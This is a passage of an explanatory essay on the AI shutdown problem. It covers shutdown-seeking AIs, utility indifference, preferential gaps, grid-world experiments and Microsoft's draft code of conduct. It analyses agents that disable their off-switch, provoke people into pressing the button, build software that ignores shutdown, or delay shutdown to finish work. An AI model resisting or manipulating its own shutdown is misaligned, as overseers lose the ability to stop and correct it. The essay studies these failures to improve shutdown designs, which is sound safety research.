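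An AI that works well for years creates a different problem. Conitzer imagines people becoming extremely dependent on an AI, perhaps even for their survival, before it finds a way to shut down. They could go back to an earlier, less capable version if the shutdown did not cause too much immediate damage. But if the AI used a widely publicised discovery to shut down, the earlier versions may be able to use it too. For example, if the button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock and somebody publishes a way to break that type of lock, every AI with access to the paper might shut down on the same day.

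Owners should therefore avoid using the same exit for all their systems, and keep a backup without the shutdown goal for essential services. The backup would need other safeguards, but it could be a much simpler program.

### Refusing the bargain

One reader of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* expected a clever AI to refuse to work for a promise of shutdown. The reader saw the promise as a threat, because the designers create an AI that wants to be shut down and then keep it running until it does what they want. Refusing would remove the reason to make the threat, just as a government's policy of never paying kidnappers removes the reason to take hostages.

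The post's author replied that an AI able to reason this way should be shutting down instead of working, so the tripwire should already have caught it. The reader answered that even working to earn a shutdown requires the AI to choose a means to an end. But many simple agents can do that without being able to reason about why people created them.

The reader preferred to use the shutdown goal as a warning. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable AIs that want only to shut down. Once one succeeded, people would know that more capable AIs were too dangerous to build until developers could make them safe. The author agreed that this was better and needed fewer assumptions. The plan resembles the process in Conitzer's theorem, and it doesn't rely on the AI accepting a bargain. However, the AIs would do no useful work, and the plan still depends on people stopping when they get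 the warning.

The same reader asked why designers who could give an AI such a precise shutdown goal would not use the same methods to make it care about the task directly. The author thought that shutting down at once, without creating successors or making elaborate plans, might be an unusually easy goal to teach. Stopping requires less knowledge of human values than most tasks, but the goal has to exclude so many harmful ways of stopping that much of this advantage may disappear.

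### Creating a mind that wants to end

Another reader objected morally to creating a mind that wishes not to exist. The reader thought this might be fine, but might also be like creating someone in constant, extreme suffering. The author added the concern to the post, but suspected it came mostly from a comparison with suicidal people, and that an AI's unfulfilled wish to end might be no worse than any other unfulfilled goal.

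The AI's choices can't show whether staying on would be painful for it. As Soares and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every utility leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. The AI would therefore choose the same way whether being off was worth 100 and staying on 0, or being off was worth 0 and staying on −100. If it has feelings, the first case might be like looking forward to something and the second like being in pain until it stops. But nobody knows whether an AI's feelings would correspond to these numbers.

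The objection is more serious for a safety valve than for most designs, because the valve is meant to keep an ordinary AI from getting what it wants most. A company might run thousands of copies in this state for years. If there is a real chance they can suffer, short test runs are easier to defend than long-term use.

### An AI that is indifferent to the button

The main alternative is the kind of AI that Soares and colleagues want, which has no reason to cause or prevent the press. It should do its normal work until somebody presses the button, and then shut down. It should also make sure that any AIs it builds obey shutdown commands.

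They examine a method called utility indifference, which builds on work by Stuart Armstrong. The AI has a normal utility function, *U*ₙ, and a shutdown utility function, *U*ₛ. If nobody presses the button, the AI gets *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it gets *U*ₛ + *f*, where *f* is a correction that makes the two cases equally good on average:

*f* = E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press]

Here E is the expected value given the action the AI has just chosen. Suppose the AI expects 10 from its normal work and 1 from shutting down. The correction is then 9, so it expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If the expected value of its work rises to 50, the correction rises to 49. The AI never gains by changing the chance of a press, so it won't accept even a tiny loss to do so. After a press, *f* is fixed, so the AI maximizes *U*ₛ by shutting down.

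The main difficulty is that the AI also has no reason to keep other systems under control. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that software which obeys the shutdown button is very slightly less efficient:

| Software the AI writes | Value of normal work | Value of shutdown | Correction | Total value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the machinery after a press | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
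| Keeps the machinery running after a press | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The AI writes the dangerous software to gain 0.01, because the correction compensates it for any harm to the value of shutdown. Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, since the compensation is central to the method.

The method can also give the AI a reason to cause a press. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button will stay unpressed only after heads, so the case without a press will be worth 10. The correction makes the case with a press worth 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. In effect, it acts as if arranging to be shut down after tails prevented tails. An AI without access to the button might instead plan to do something destructive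 after tails, so that people press it. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expected values might solve this.

Goldstein and Robinson argue against indifference on practical grounds. They think designers can train an AI to seek shutdown by rewarding it for shutting down, but would find it much harder to train the exact balance that indifference requires. They accept that indifference is better at avoiding manipulation, but consider manipulation a less serious problem.

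They are probably right that the balance is harder to achieve, but a small mistake matters less. Suppose the correction is too large by 1, and the AI could raise the chance of a press by 80 percentage points by misbehaving. It would gain only 0.8. An AI deliberately designed to value shutdown at 100 more than its work would gain 80 from the same misbehavior. A slightly faulty indifferent AI would therefore usually have much less reason to provoke people into pressing the button.

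### An AI that doesn't compare long and short lives

Exact indifference is fragile, because even a tiny improvement to one option makes an agent prefer it. In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Someone with a preferential gap between careers in law and music may still be undecided if the law firm offers another dollar a year, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would take the job in law.

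According to Thorstad, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length. It may prefer a five-step life in which it collects three coins to one in which it collects two, but it has no preference between a two-step life and a five-step life.

To see how this could help, suppose an agent might live for two steps or five. If it leaves its off-switch alone, each is equally likely, and it collects one coin per step. Spending a step on disabling the switch raises the chance of a long life to 90 percent, but costs a coin in either case:

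| What the agent does | Coins in a short life | Coins in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 2 | 5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Disables the switch | 1 | 4 | 90% | 3.7 |

An ordinary agent disables the switch because 3.7 is more than 3.5. An agent that compares only lives of the same length should leave the switch alone, because disabling it gives the agent fewer coins whether its life is short or long.

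Giving an agent no preferences about the button could avoid a trade-off that Thornley proves for agents that have such preferences. An agent must be patient to be useful, but the more patient it is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments Thorstad reviews, trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds. They scored the agents on usefulness, which measures how many coins an agent collects compared with the most it could have collected in a life of that length. They also scored them on neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available length:

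neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

Here Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's life has length *l*. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad's main criticism is that such an agent gives up too much. One grid-world game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect both coins, but a neutral agent chooses at random. If the longer game offered 101 coins and the shorter one 1, the ordinary agent would get 101 and the neutral agent would average 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

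Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The agent similarly ignores how its actions affect how long it runs.

The comparison is fair, but ignoring that effect is also what stops the agent from disabling its off-switch. Losing the extra coins is acceptable when they come from resisting shutdown, but not when running longer is harmless, as when a robot recharges its battery. A neutral agent doesn't distinguish between these cases.

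The random choice can also be dangerous. In the off-switch example, the agent could have a long life whatever it did. If disabling the switch were the only way to have a long life, a perfectly neutral agent would disable it half the time. Designers would have to make sure that an agent never faces this choice.

### Allowing an AI to encourage its own shutdown

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad drops the requirement that an AI must not try to cause its own shutdown, since causing it might prevent a catastrophe. In his version, when an AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, the AI should shut down if people ask and should not try to prevent them from asking. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently.

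Dropping the requirement allows shutdown-seeking AI. The goal can't be added to an indifferent AI, because an AI can't both want the button pressed and have no reason to cause the press. Under Thorstad's version, an AI with the plain shutdown goal easily meets the two conditions about shutdown, but getting competent work from it is still the hard part.

But the ban on causing shutdown also prohibited the AI from provoking people into shutting it down. An AI that creates a danger so that people will ask it to stop, and then obeys, satisfies both of Thorstad's conditions about shutdown. If designers drop the ban, they need another rule against such provocation.

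Thorstad also questions whether resistance to shutdown is likely enough to justify a high safety tax, and examines a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent in a situation it never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For each function that favours shutdown, they swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the new function favours staying on. The more of these recurring states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

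Thorstad replies that training affects what an AI does in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either. This is a good objection to the assumption, though AI systems still learn the wrong goals. If the assumption were true, an AI trained to seek shutdown would also be unlikely to seek it in new situations. The argument therefore gives designers little reason to choose a shutdown goal over other kinds of training.

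Microsoft's draft code for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, requires them to accept shutdown. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, and it should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). A model must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

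These rules address the conflict researchers have seen in current models, which sometimes delay a shutdown to finish their work. A model that accepts shutdown also has no reason to provoke people into shutting it down. But its acceptance protects people only if they notice the danger and decide to act in time. Conitzer's safety valve is meant to work without this. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, so it is too early to know how well models will follow the rules.
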